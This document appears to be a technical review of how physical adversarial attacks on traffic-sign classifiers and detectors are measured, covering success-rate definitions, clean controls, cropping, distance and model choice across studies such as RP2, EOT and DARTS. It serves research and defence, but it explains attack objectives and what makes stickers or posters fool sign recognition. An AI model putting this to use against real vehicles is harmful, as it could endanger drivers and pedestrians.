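# Evaluating physical adversarial attacks on traffic signs: camera framing, cropping, image sampling and the choice of target model

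## What counts as success for an attack on a road sign

A physical adversarial attack on a road sign is a printed pattern, a sticker or a projected light that makes a computer vision model misread the sign or miss it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found direct evidence of camera-based sign recognition in cars from at least 13 of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Researchers who test an attack usually report an attack success rate, the share of counted images, video frames or runs in which the attack achieved its stated goal. A run is one complete approach to a sign, from first sight to passing it. The rate depends on the pattern and on how the tester filmed the sign, cropped and resized the images, and counted the results.

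Attacks on road signs use adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine learning model gets them wrong. Before the tests on signs, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) examined whether such changes still work after being photographed. The team printed clean and altered images on office paper, photographed the pages with a phone, cut out each image automatically and gave it to an image classifier. The classifier still misclassified a large share of the altered images. Even this simple test needed a rule about which photographs to count. The team discarded any photograph in which the software could not find the markers in the corners of the page, typically 3% to 6% of the images.

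On the road, the attacker controls only the surface of the sign. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who can change objects in the world but has no access to the car's sensors or its data. Such an attacker cannot edit pixels or choose where the camera will be. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, doubt the threat mainly because the attacker cannot control the camera's position. One fixed pattern has to work as the distance, angle and light change, and after a printer has shifted its colours.

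### One scene, two kinds of model

Take a photograph from behind a windscreen: a street, a parked car, two pedestrians and, small at the right-hand edge, a stop sign.

A sign classifier is a model that takes a picture filled mostly by one sign and outputs one label. Given a picture of the whole street, it would still output one label from its list of signs, but that label would mean very little. Someone therefore has to cut the sign out of the full picture first, which is called cropping. Given a cropped picture of a stop sign, the classifier outputs "stop".

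A sign detector finds the signs in a whole scene and outputs a box, a label and a confidence score for each. Many of the detectors in published tests are general-purpose models that also detect other objects, so the same photograph might yield a box marked "stop sign, 93%" along with boxes for the car and the pedestrians. YOLO v2, a fast detector that Eykholt and colleagues attacked in 2018, divides the picture into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in all. The software discards every box whose score falls below a threshold, then removes overlapping duplicates. To hide a stop sign from the detector, an attack must push the sign's score below the threshold in all of those boxes, whereas an attack on a classifier only has to change one label.

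### From the sign to the car's decision

An altered sign affects a car through eight stages: the sign, the camera, the frame, the crop or box, the resized input, the model's output, the rule for combining frames, and the car's action. Most published success rates measure the attack's effect at one of these stages, and the tester makes a choice at each one.

The tester first decides what to print and how large. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, bought a real stop sign and attached printed stickers to it. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports tests with A4 printouts, which are much smaller than road signs. The tester then either photographs the sign from fixed, measured distances and angles (a stationary test) or films it from an approaching vehicle (a drive-by test).

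A drive-by video contains hundreds of frames, and choosing which to test and count is called frame sampling. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, scored every frame of their videos. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, took every tenth frame, because a car probably could not classify every frame.

The sign must then be cropped from the frame. For a classifier, the tester or a program draws a bounding box, a rectangle around the sign, and crops to it. A detector draws its own bounding boxes, which seldom fit exactly. The software also resamples the image, changing the number of pixels to suit the model's fixed input size. The change can be drastic. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, point out that the sign classifiers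 in the 2017 tests accepted images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

Whether a sign counts as detected depends on the confidence threshold the tester sets. Chen and colleagues accepted any detection with a confidence of at least 30%, rather than their software's default of 50%, to make the test harder for their own attack. Thresholds can also differ within one study. In their 2018 paper, Eykholt and colleagues ran the same videos through YOLO v2 with a threshold of 10% and through a version of Faster R-CNN whose default is 80%. A stop sign detected with 60% confidence would count as found at the 10% threshold but as hidden at 80%.

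Next, the tester combines the results from many frames into one, usually by reporting the share of frames in which the attack worked. The tester can also take a majority vote over the frames or give a single verdict for a whole video. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) judges whole videos and counts a success when the system recognises the sign that the attacker specified.

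Few tests measure how the car responds. Wang and colleagues tested complete production cars and counted a hiding attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to react to it. Three of their four cars had what can be called sign memory, meaning that the system keeps a detected sign in force until the car has passed it. With sign memory, an attack's success rate across frames can differ greatly from its success rate against the car. Suppose that an attack always fails in one half of the approach and always works in the other. It succeeds in 50% of frames, but it never hides a real sign from a car with sign memory, while a false sign with the same score always appears.

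### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

A success rate also needs a stated goal. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack need only prevent the right one. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) write the targeted goal as *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t* and the untargeted goal as *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*), where *f* is the model, *x* is the clean picture, *δ* is the change to it and *t* is the chosen label.

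An attack on a detector can have two further goals, because a detector also determines whether there is anything to label. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it report a sign that is not there. Some papers call these disappearance and creation attacks.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the attacker's goal. Chen and colleagues made an altered stop sign that was meant to make Faster R-CNN see a person, and filmed it while driving towards it in a parking lot. Of the 405 video frames, the detector labelled the sign a person in 190, found nothing at the sign in 214, and correctly found a stop sign in one. The same video therefore gives a success rate of 47% for a targeted attack, 53% for a hiding attack, and 99.8% for an untargeted attack, where any error counts.

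Testers must also state what the attacker knew. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's structure and weights, and can calculate which changes to the sign will most harm the model's performance. With black-box access, the attacker has neither, but can build the attack against a freely available model and hope that it also works on the target. An attack's effect on a model other than the one it was built against is called transfer. The literature is inconsistent in how it classifies transfer. Guesmi and colleagues file it under "grey-box" attacks, whereas Wang and colleagues treat it as the most realistic kind of black-box attack.

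An attack can fail to transfer even between two models in the same car. In a test from *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a car approached a printed stop sign optimised to fool its object detector. The detector failed at 25 and 20 metres, but a second model in the car, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still detected the sign at both distances. A reported success rate therefore needs to identify both the sign and the model.

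### Counting against a clean sign

Models also misread unaltered signs, particularly when the signs are small, distant or badly lit. An attack should get no credit for those errors. As a clean control, the tester films the unaltered sign and processes the images in exactly the same way as those of the altered sign. An image of the altered sign counts only if the model read the unaltered sign correctly from the same place.

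Eykholt and colleagues wrote this down in 2017 for their stationary tests:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} \mathbb{1}\{f(A(c)) = y^* \;\wedge\; f(c) = y\}}{\sum_{c \in C} \mathbb{1}\{f(c) = y\}}$$

Here *C* is the set of clean pictures, *c* is one of them, and *A*(*c*) is the picture of the altered sign from the same distance and angle. The true label is *y*, and *y*\* is the wrong label that the attacker wants. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts the positions where the model classified the clean sign correctly, and the numerator counts how many of these also had the altered sign classified as *y*\*. For an untargeted attack, *f*(*A*(*c*)) ≠ *y* replaces *f*(*A*(*c*)) = *y*\*.

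Suppose that a tester photographs both signs from 20 positions, with these results:

| | Altered sign misread | Altered sign read correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign read correctly | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Clean sign misread | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The controlled rate is 12 out of 16, or 75%. The naive rate, which ignores the clean sign, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. This five-point gap grows quickly as conditions get harder. If the model could read the clean sign from only 8 of the 20 positions, and misread the altered sign from 2 of those 8 and from all of the other 12, the naive rate would be 70% and the controlled rate 25%.

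An attack can look successful in a real test because the detector also misses most of the clean signs. In their first 2017 paper, Lu and colleagues printed clean and altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 1.5 metres. A YOLO detector found the sign in 27% of the photographs of one altered set, which looks like a 73% success rate, but it found the clean signs in only 28%. Practically all of the apparent success came from the small printouts, the distance and the detector. At half a metre, the detector found 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the clean ones, so the attack did have an effect at that distance.

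Lu and colleagues expressed this as a relative detection rate, the altered figure divided by the clean one. This check is useful but looser, since it compares totals rather than matched pairs. For another altered set it came to 118%, so the detector found the altered signs more often than the clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues had earlier used a "destruction rate", the share of working adversarial images that stop working after printing and photographing. They too counted only images whose clean version the model had classified correctly, but their clean version was the digital file. If the camera alone causes the model to misclassify a picture, the destruction rate wrongly counts the attack as having survived. The 2017 formula avoids this because both pictures pass through the camera. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar image recognition, uses the untargeted version of this formula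 under the name "fooling rate".

Published studies differ in whether and how they test the unaltered sign. *The Outline of Deception* reports that all four of its models classified every matching clean image correctly, so the naive and controlled rates are identical. Chen and colleagues stood a real stop sign next to the altered one, and the detector found the real one in every frame. Zhao and colleagues divided the fooled frames by all the frames and tested the original sign separately. In their 2018 detector study, Eykholt and colleagues also divided by all the frames. They reported 156 missed signs in 215 outdoor frames, or 72.5%, without a clean control, so we can't tell in how many of those 156 frames the detector would also have missed an ordinary stop sign.

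The control shrinks the sample, and with 16 usable positions a single picture changes the result by more than six percentage points. Appearing attacks need a different version of the control because they have no clean sign to film. The natural substitute is to film the same scene without the printed pattern, to show that the detector does not report a sign there.

### One hundred percent and zero

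In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues used their RP2 attack to design stickers that made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign in 100% of laboratory images. Lu and colleagues then ran two standard detectors on the pictures printed in that paper, and both detected every altered stop sign, a hiding rate of 0%. These two figures alone don't show how much of the gap comes from the attack and how much from the way it was measured.

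There is good reason to suspect the measurement. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) argues that results from physical tests cannot be compared across papers because the angles, distances, lighting and sometimes even the printers differ. Its benchmark draws attack patterns realistically onto 14,651 road signs in real street photographs. Existing attacks failed on most of these images, although similar attacks approach 100% success on simpler digital tests. The 2017 case is unusually clean because both teams used the same pictures, so the stickers cannot explain the difference. In most other comparisons, the pattern, camera positions, model and rule for counting successes all change at once.

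## Attacks built against sign classifiers

Eykholt and colleagues designed the 2017 stickers with their Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) method, which targets sign classifiers. Many later studies of altered signs reused its models, its test procedure or both.

### The RP2 objective

RP2 looks for one pattern that makes a classifier output a chosen wrong label from many distances and angles. It assumes white-box access. A computer adjusts the pattern repeatedly to make this sum as small as possible:

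$$\lambda\,\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

Here *δ* is the pattern, *f* is the classifier and *y*\* is the label the attacker wants. *M* is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign.

The first term penalises the size of the pattern. The double bars denote the total change inside the mask, and *λ* sets how much that change counts. A high *λ* gives a fainter pattern, which people are less likely to notice but which tends to affect the model less.

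The second term, the non-printability score (NPS), penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Each colour in the pattern contributes the product of its distances from all the printable colours, and the score is the sum of these products. A printable colour is at distance zero from itself, so it adds nothing to the score.

The third term makes the attack work under changing conditions. *J* is the loss, which is low when the classifier confidently outputs *y*\* and high otherwise. 𝔼 is an average over pictures *x*ᵢ of the sign from a varied collection *X*ⱽ. To build this collection, the team photographed the sign at different distances and angles and in different light, then made synthetic variants by cropping at random and changing the brightness and geometry. *T*ᵢ fits the pattern to each picture, so that the pattern turns and shrinks with the sign.

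Averaging the loss over several pictures favours a pattern that works fairly well in all of them over one that works very well in only one. If one pattern has a loss of 0.1 in one picture and 5 in nine others, and a second has a loss of 1 in all ten, their average losses are 4.51 and 1, so the computer selects the second pattern.

### Simulated conditions or real photographs

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed the same idea under the name expectation over transformation (EOT). They used only simulated changes, and searched for the altered image *x*′ that maximises

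$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\,t(x))\big]$$

Each *t* is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of lighting or a complete 3D rendering of an object. *P* is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's label, and *d* measures how different the altered and original images look after the transformation. The attack draws new transformations at each step.

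The team tested the method on a 3D-printed turtle and a 3D-printed baseball, photographing each 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31 and labelled it correctly in 10. It labelled the unaltered prints correctly every time.

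The two teams disagreed about how to choose the conditions. Eykholt and colleagues argued that simulation can miss subtle physical effects, so they added real photographs. Athalye and colleagues objected that RP2 needs many photographs of every object and has no clear extension to three dimensions. The lack of a three-dimensional extension hardly matters for a flat sign, but the need for many photographs does, and several later attacks on signs relied on simulation alone.

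Neither method is guaranteed to work outside the conditions it averages over, and covering a wider range usually requires a more visible change. The simulated camera distance for the 3D prints ranged only from 2.5 to 3 units, a factor of 1.2, while the distance from a car to a sign changes by a factor of eight as the car approaches from 40 feet to 5 feet. A test that stays within the range used to build the pattern will probably give a higher success rate than one that goes beyond it, so a tester should report both the range used to build the pattern and the range tested.

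### The two classifiers and the two-stage test

Eykholt and colleagues trained two classifiers. They trained one, LISA-CNN, on LISA, a dataset of American road signs. The dataset has 47 kinds of sign, many of them rare, so the team kept only the 17 most common. The model, a simple neural network with three convolutional layers, labelled 91% of test images correctly.

GTSRB-CNN was trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 kinds of sign, and reached 95.7% accuracy. The team had no German stop sign to film, so they replaced the benchmark's stop signs with American ones from LISA. Both classifiers take 32-by-32-pixel crops as input.

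For the stationary test, the team photographed each sign from 15 positions. They used five angles from 0° to 60° at 5 feet, three angles up to 30° at 10 feet, two angles (0° and 15°) at both 15 and 20 feet, and only a straight-ahead view at 25, 30 and 40 feet. Eight of the 15 positions were within 10 feet (about 3 metres) of the sign.

For the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a phone in a car and started filming about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign. They drove straight towards it at up to 20 mph and stopped filming as they passed. They then classified every tenth frame.

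In both tests, a person cropped every picture by hand to resemble the pictures used to build the pattern. When the team later cropped at random, the classifier gave fewer pictures the attacker's label.

### What the stickers achieved

The team altered stop signs in three ways. They printed a poster of a complete stop sign with faint changes across its face, attached stickers resembling graffiti to a real sign, and attached abstract black and white stickers to a real sign. They wanted LISA-CNN to classify the stop signs as 45 mph speed limit signs and GTSRB-CNN to classify them as speed limit 80 signs.

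| Alteration | Classifier | Stationary test | Drive-by test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | not reported |
| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 (80%) | 87.5% |

LISA-CNN classified the clean sign correctly from every position and in every sampled frame, so its errors on the altered signs came from the alterations. The abstract stickers succeeded slightly more often against GTSRB-CNN in the drive-by test than in the stationary test, but the difference is about one of the 15 photographs.

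The mix of test positions also affects the measured success rate. The graffiti stickers worked in 3 of 8 positions within 10 feet and in all 7 positions from 15 feet outwards. They would therefore have scored 100% if the team had started at 15 feet, and 20% if it had tested only at 5 feet.

A success rate also doesn't show how narrowly an attack succeeded. Two pictures of the sign with abstract stickers each count as one success against LISA-CNN. At 5 feet and 45°, the classifier gave the sign a 37% probability of being a speed limit sign and a 31% probability of being a stop sign. At 15 feet, straight ahead, the probabilities were 79% and 5%.

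In a further test, the team changed only the arrow on a right-turn sign and increased *λ* to keep the change faint. LISA-CNN labelled it a stop sign, as intended, in 11 of 15 pictures (73.33%) and gave other wrong labels in the remaining four. If any wrong label had counted as a success, as in an untargeted attack, the success rate would have been 100%.

### Software that finds the sign first

In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) replaced the hand cropping with software. Their program finds the edges in each frame and searches them for circles using the Hough transform, a standard method for locating simple shapes. It crops each circle, resamples the crop to 32 by 32 pixels and passes it to a classifier trained on GTSRB. If the classifier's confidence is low, the program discards the result. This is closer to what a car has to do, although the first stage finds circles of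 any kind, and only the classifier separates signs from other circles.

The team altered circular traffic signs, company logos and blank signs. Altering the last two is in effect an appearing attack. They needed only one image to build each pattern, and they varied that image by simulating changes in perspective, brightness and size.

They printed the results 30 inches (76 cm) across and mounted them on a pole. A car approached from about 25 metres away at 16 km/h, and the program processed every fifth frame. It output the attacker's label for 92.82% of the detected traffic signs, 52.50% of the logos and 96.51% of the custom signs made from blanks. Each figure is an average over two signs, with three runs per sign.

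These rates leave out every frame in which the program found no sign. If it found the sign in 40 of 100 frames and the classifier output the attacker's label in 38 of those 40, the rate would be 95%, although the attack worked in only 38% of all frames. Leaving out the frames with no detected sign makes sense for judging the classifier alone, but judging the whole system requires counting them too.

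The team also selected which signs to print by first testing hundreds of candidates in simulation. The classifier gave the attacker's label to 36.65% of the altered traffic sign images, 65.07% of the logos and 18.72% of the custom signs. The team then printed two of each kind that had done well. This selection is realistic, since a real attacker would probably do the same. But the 96.51% figure comes from two of the most promising of 180 custom signs, so it is weak evidence of how often the method produces a sign that works.

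Selection affects the transfer results even more. When Sitawarin and colleagues ran the drive-by videos through a second classifier trained on the same data, the best altered traffic sign succeeded in 96.68% of detections. Among the digital versions of all the altered signs, 7.14% transferred.

### The same networks with different training data

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) criticised the field for repeatedly testing attacks on LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. Researchers usually trained each network only on the dataset it was named after, so they couldn't tell whether a weakness came from the network's design or from its training data.

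The team trained both designs on both datasets. They added CNN-STN, an established sign classifier with a component that can straighten the picture, and five general-purpose networks, including ResNet18 and MobileNetv2. All eight took images of 32 by 32 pixels as input. For each model, the team altered a stop sign and a speed limit sign, each with one inconspicuous pattern and one that was easier to see.

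In tests on digital images, the LISA-CNN design was the easiest to fool. The general-purpose networks were mostly harder, and two of them, MobileNetv2 and ShuffleNetV2, resisted both kinds of pattern. The team then printed the altered stop signs for the three established designs, pinned them to a white wall and filmed them with an approaching camera. The targeted success rates were:

| Network design | Trained on LISA, inconspicuous | Trained on LISA, visible | Trained on GTSRB, inconspicuous | Trained on GTSRB, visible |
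|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52.01% | 61.0% | 2.71% | 4.62% |
| CNN-STN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Changing the training data for the LISA-CNN design cut the success rate of the inconspicuous attack from 100% to 1.71%, so a rate of 100% against LISA-CNN is poor evidence about sign classifiers in general. Pavlitska and colleagues suspect that models trained on LISA are easier to fool because the dataset is small. Their version had 6,834 images, compared with 51,839 in GTSRB.

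The study recommends testing new attacks on a broader range of models, including more robust general-purpose ones. It did not include those models in its own printed tests, so its evidence that they are harder to fool comes only from digital images. The CNN-STN results also show the risk of relying on digital tests. Digital patterns fooled that model, but three of the four printed versions never worked, and the team could not fully explain why.

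The rates of 2.71% and 4.62% for GTSRB-CNN are far below the 80% that RP2 achieved in 2017. Pavlitska and colleagues used a similar attack but left out the real photographs, so the low rates are consistent with the argument that simulation misses physical effects. The comparison doesn't prove that argument, because the stickers, training data and filming also differed.

### Cropped printouts in 2025

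*The Outline of Deception*, published in December 2025, uses newer networks but keeps the cropped photographs. Its untargeted attack, TSEP-Attack, places a thin pattern around the edge of a sign, covering less than 10% of the image on average. The team trained four classifiers on a dataset with 58 kinds of sign: a version of GTSRB-CNN, ResNet18, ResNet50 and MobileNetV3. All four take images of 128 by 128 pixels, which have 16 times as many pixels as the images used by the 2017 models.

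On 265 digital images, each model's best success rate during 100 rounds of training was between 80% and 92%. For the physical test, the team printed the patterns built against GTSRB-CNN, which had transferred best. They photographed the A4 sheets in daylight with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, head-on and at 15° to either side, and cropped the photographs before classifying them.

The attack succeeded in 78.3% of the photographs against GTSRB-CNN itself. With the same photographs, it succeeded in 43.3% against MobileNetV3, 46.7% against ResNet18 and 51.7% against ResNet50. The choice of model therefore changed the success rate by up to 35 percentage points for the same printed signs.

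The success rate against GTSRB-CNN hardly changed with angle but fell with distance. The study attributes this fall partly to the small printouts. Even the farthest photographs correspond to a fairly close view of a real sign. A sign printed across the 21 cm width of an A4 sheet looks as large from 1.5 metres as a 76 cm stop sign does from 5.4 metres. The test had no approaching vehicle, so it reproduced road conditions less fully than the 2017 drive-by test did.

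### What 2026 studies kept and changed

*AdvScene* (2026) argues that evaluation remains limited despite advances in attack design, and calls for more systematic evaluation based on whole scenes. Several other 2026 studies still start from cropped signs.

In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) tested a training method meant to make classifiers harder to fool. They built their attacks, including RP2, against the two 2017 classifiers, then gave the altered images to four newer, general-purpose networks. With ordinary training, these networks labelled 96% to 99% of the clean GTSRB images correctly, but only 50% to 67% of the RP2 images.

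This result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that general-purpose networks are harder to fool, because Pavlitska and colleagues counted only the attacker's chosen label as a success, while a fall in accuracy includes every wrong label. The new training method raised accuracy on the RP2 images by 1.9 to 5.1 percentage points. Since the attacks targeted other models, the test doesn't show how well the method would hold up against patterns built to defeat it.

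*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) also uses GTSRB. A certified defence can prove for a given image that no patch up to a certain size would change the label. An existing defence does this by covering parts of the image and checking that the label stays the same. It works badly on signs because the cover can hide the digits of a speed limit. With ordinary training it certified at most 4.8% of the images, and mask-aware training raised this to between 53.5% and 60.0%.

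The study also attacked the classifiers with a new patch computed for each image. In that respect, this is easier than an attack on the road, where one fixed pattern must work in every frame.

Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) moved further from the 2017 design in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*. They placed a spinning display of infrared lights in front of real signs. People can't see the lights, but a camera without an infrared filter can. They tested ten classifiers and two detectors, none of which was LISA-CNN or GTSRB-CNN. For the stationary test, they filmed 30-second clips from 5 to 20 metres and measured the share of frames given a wrong label. As a control, they filmed the display with its lights off.

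Different models processed the same footage, so only the model could account for differences in the results. At 10 metres, with the display showing a full circle in front of a stop sign, the attack's success rate was 0% against ConvNeXt base and 100% against ResNet-152, both trained on GTSRB.

Kühr and colleagues also ran their drive-by test five times, while few earlier studies had run one more than two or three times. In each run, a car approached a speed limit sign from 30 metres, at no more than 10 km/h, in an indoor car park. The success rate against ResNet-50 ranged from 28% to 64%, although the sign, the display and the model stayed the same. With that much variation, a rate from one or two runs could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low.

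## Distance, angle and the size of the sign in the picture

Many of the tests described so far took place within 30 metres of the sign, and several within 5. Distance determines how many pixels the sign and any pattern on it cover in the picture.

### How many pixels a sign covers

In an ideal camera, the width of a sign in the picture follows from similar triangles:

$$w = \frac{f\,W}{Z}$$

Here *w* is the sign's width in pixels, *W* is its real width, and *Z* is its distance along the direction in which the camera points. The focal length in pixels, *f*, is the lens's focal length divided by the width of one pixel on the sensor. A 4 mm lens over pixels 0.004 mm wide has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. With that camera, a stop sign 0.76 m (30 inches) wide has these widths:

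| Distance | Width in the picture | A test that used this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 76 m | 10 pixels | Eykholt and colleagues, start of the drive-by test |
| 30 m | 25 pixels | *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, farthest frames |
| 12 m | 63 pixels | Eykholt and colleagues, farthest stationary position |
| 1.5 m | 507 pixels | Eykholt and colleagues, nearest stationary position |

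The sign's width in the picture doubles each time the distance halves, so the sign stays small for most of the approach. It is narrower than 32 pixels, the input width of the 2017 classifiers, until the car is 24 metres away. By then the car has covered more than two thirds of an approach that began at 76 metres.

The formula also applies to details within a pattern. A stripe 1 cm wide covers one pixel at 10 metres, and beyond that distance neighbouring stripes blend together. A block 10 cm wide still covers about three pixels at 30 metres. Fine patterns therefore blur sooner than coarse ones as the camera moves away.

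The range of distances in a test can change its result completely. The attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, called DiffSign, is an appearing attack: a 60 cm poster that detectors report as a sign. On a sunny day, viewed head-on, it made the YOLO v4 detector report a stop sign in these shares of frames:

| 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | Average |
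|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 93% | 44% | 32% | 17% | 64% |

The average would have been 98% in a test that covered only the nearest 15 metres and 31% in one that covered only the farthest 15 metres. But attacks don't always work better at closer range. A DiffSign poster imitating a 5 km/h speed limit fooled the Faster R-CNN detector in every frame between 5 and 15 metres, but in only 53% of frames within 5 metres.

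### Small prints and close views

Researchers often print signs on A4 paper because full-size signs are expensive and awkward to handle. With the same camera, a small print covers as many pixels as a real sign at a greater distance:

$$Z_{\text{real}} = Z_{\text{print}} \times \frac{W_{\text{real}}}{W_{\text{print}}}$$

A 0.76 m stop sign is 3.6 times as wide as a sign printed across the 0.21 m width of an A4 sheet. The printed sign therefore looks as large in a photograph taken from 0.5 m as the real sign does from 1.8 m, and as large from 1.5 m as the real sign does from 5.4 m.

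If the test camera differs from the car's, the result must also be multiplied by the ratio of the car camera's focal length to the test camera's, both in pixels. For example, if a phone has a focal length of 3,000 pixels and the car's camera has 1,000, the A4 sign at 1.5 metres covers as many pixels in the phone's picture as a real sign at 1.8 metres does in the car's. A test with such a phone can therefore represent a much closer view than the uncorrected result would indicate.

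Matching the sign's size in pixels still leaves other differences. Moving the camera 10 cm sideways changes the viewing angle by 11° at 0.5 metres, but by only 3° at 1.8 metres. A sheet of paper also lacks the reflective surface of a road sign.

Using a full-size sign doesn't solve the problem if the camera stays close. In 2026, MohajerAnsari and colleagues attached two printed RP2 bars to a real speed limit sign, covering about 19% of its surface, and photographed it from 0.76, 2.03, 2.92 and 4.58 metres. Four networks classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases with ordinary training and in 12 of 16 with the team's new training method. The 16 cases come from only four camera distances, so they are far from 16 independent tests.

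### The July 2017 tests at two distances

Lu and colleagues argued in July 2017 that most attacks on signs would fail as the viewing distance changed. A fixed pattern produces different pixels at each distance, so they expected it to fool a model only within a narrow range. A car would then classify the sign correctly in most frames.

The team took 180 photographs of stop signs from the passenger window of a car, at various distances and angles and in different light. They used the first 100 to build patterns against a YOLO detector. They trained a sign classifier on German signs and the first 150 stop sign photographs, then used the last 30 to build patterns against it.

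They used three digital attacks. The fast sign method changes each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that most increases the model's error. They allowed changes of 51 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a strong, clearly visible change. The iterative method takes up to 20 smaller steps and keeps the total change within a limit. L-BFGS, a general optimisation method, searches for a small change that produces a chosen wrong output. Against YOLO, all three attacks pushed the detector's outputs towards zero so that it would report nothing.

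YOLO detected only 30% of the clean signs in the full photographs, and 11% in versions cropped close to the sign. Some signs were too distant or badly lit to detect in either version, but YOLO missed others only after cropping, which suggests that it also used the background.

The team then printed the clean and altered crops on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They ran YOLO on all the photographs, including those of patterns built against the classifier, so the classifier rows below show how well those patterns transfer to a detector. The table gives the detection rate for altered crops divided by the rate for clean crops, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

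| Pattern built against | Attack | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO detector | Fast sign | 88% | 104% |
| YOLO detector | Iterative | 45% | 96% |
| YOLO detector | L-BFGS | 52% | 118% |
| Sign classifier | Fast sign | 70% | 23% |
| Sign classifier | Iterative | 60% | 67% |
| Sign classifier | L-BFGS | 100% | 113% |

The iterative attack on the detector more than halved the detection rate at 0.5 metres but had almost no effect at 1.5 metres. Its destruction rate, the share of patterns that stopped working once printed, rose from 32% to 86% between those distances. The fast sign attack on the classifier became stronger with distance, as its relative detection rate fell from 70% to 23% and its destruction rate from 70% to 22%.

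Lu and colleagues explain this difference by the size of the details. The patterns built against YOLO had fine details that disappeared at a distance, while those built against the classifier were coarser and remained visible. They conclude that a pattern works best at a particular distance. This is more accurate than saying that attacks weaken as the camera moves away.

The evidence for the coarse pattern is thin, however. The classifier set had only 30 images, so the published percentages correspond to these counts:

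| Distance | Clean signs detected | Altered signs detected | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 20 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 70% |
| 1.5 m | 9 of 30 | 2 of 30 | about 23% |

Two more detections at 1.5 metres would have raised the last figure to 44%. The detector set was larger, but YOLO missed 72% of the clean prints at 1.5 metres, so most of them could not be used to test whether the attack worked.

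Lu and colleagues also built each pattern for a single digital image, without averaging over distances and angles as RP2 and EOT do. This weakened the patterns in a way that favoured the team's conclusion. In 2026, *AdvScene* tested how much this averaging matters, using computer reconstructions of real scenes. Without it, a patch hardly worked once the camera moved. Including changes of perspective, rotation and scale substantially widened the range of views in which a patch worked, whereas simulating only blur or camera noise had almost no effect. The July 2017 results are therefore good evidence that patterns built for one view fail in others, but not that every pattern must fail. Lu and colleagues left open whether someone could build a pattern that works in most views.

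They also tested clean and altered prints on the road by attaching them to a real stop sign and driving towards it several times with a webcam on the car's windscreen. They ran YOLO on two frames per second. YOLO detected all the prints later than a real sign, probably because they were smaller and less reflective. It rarely misread the altered prints. In one drive it labelled an altered print a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. The paper gives no success rate for the drives. At two frames per second, a car travelling at 30 km/h moves about 4 metres between frames.

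### Views from the side

When a photographer walks to one side of a sign and turns the camera towards it, the sign looks narrower. At an angle *θ* from head-on, its width is roughly cos *θ* times the head-on width: 97% at 15°, 71% at 45° and 50% at 60°. The height hardly changes, so the pattern loses mainly horizontal detail.

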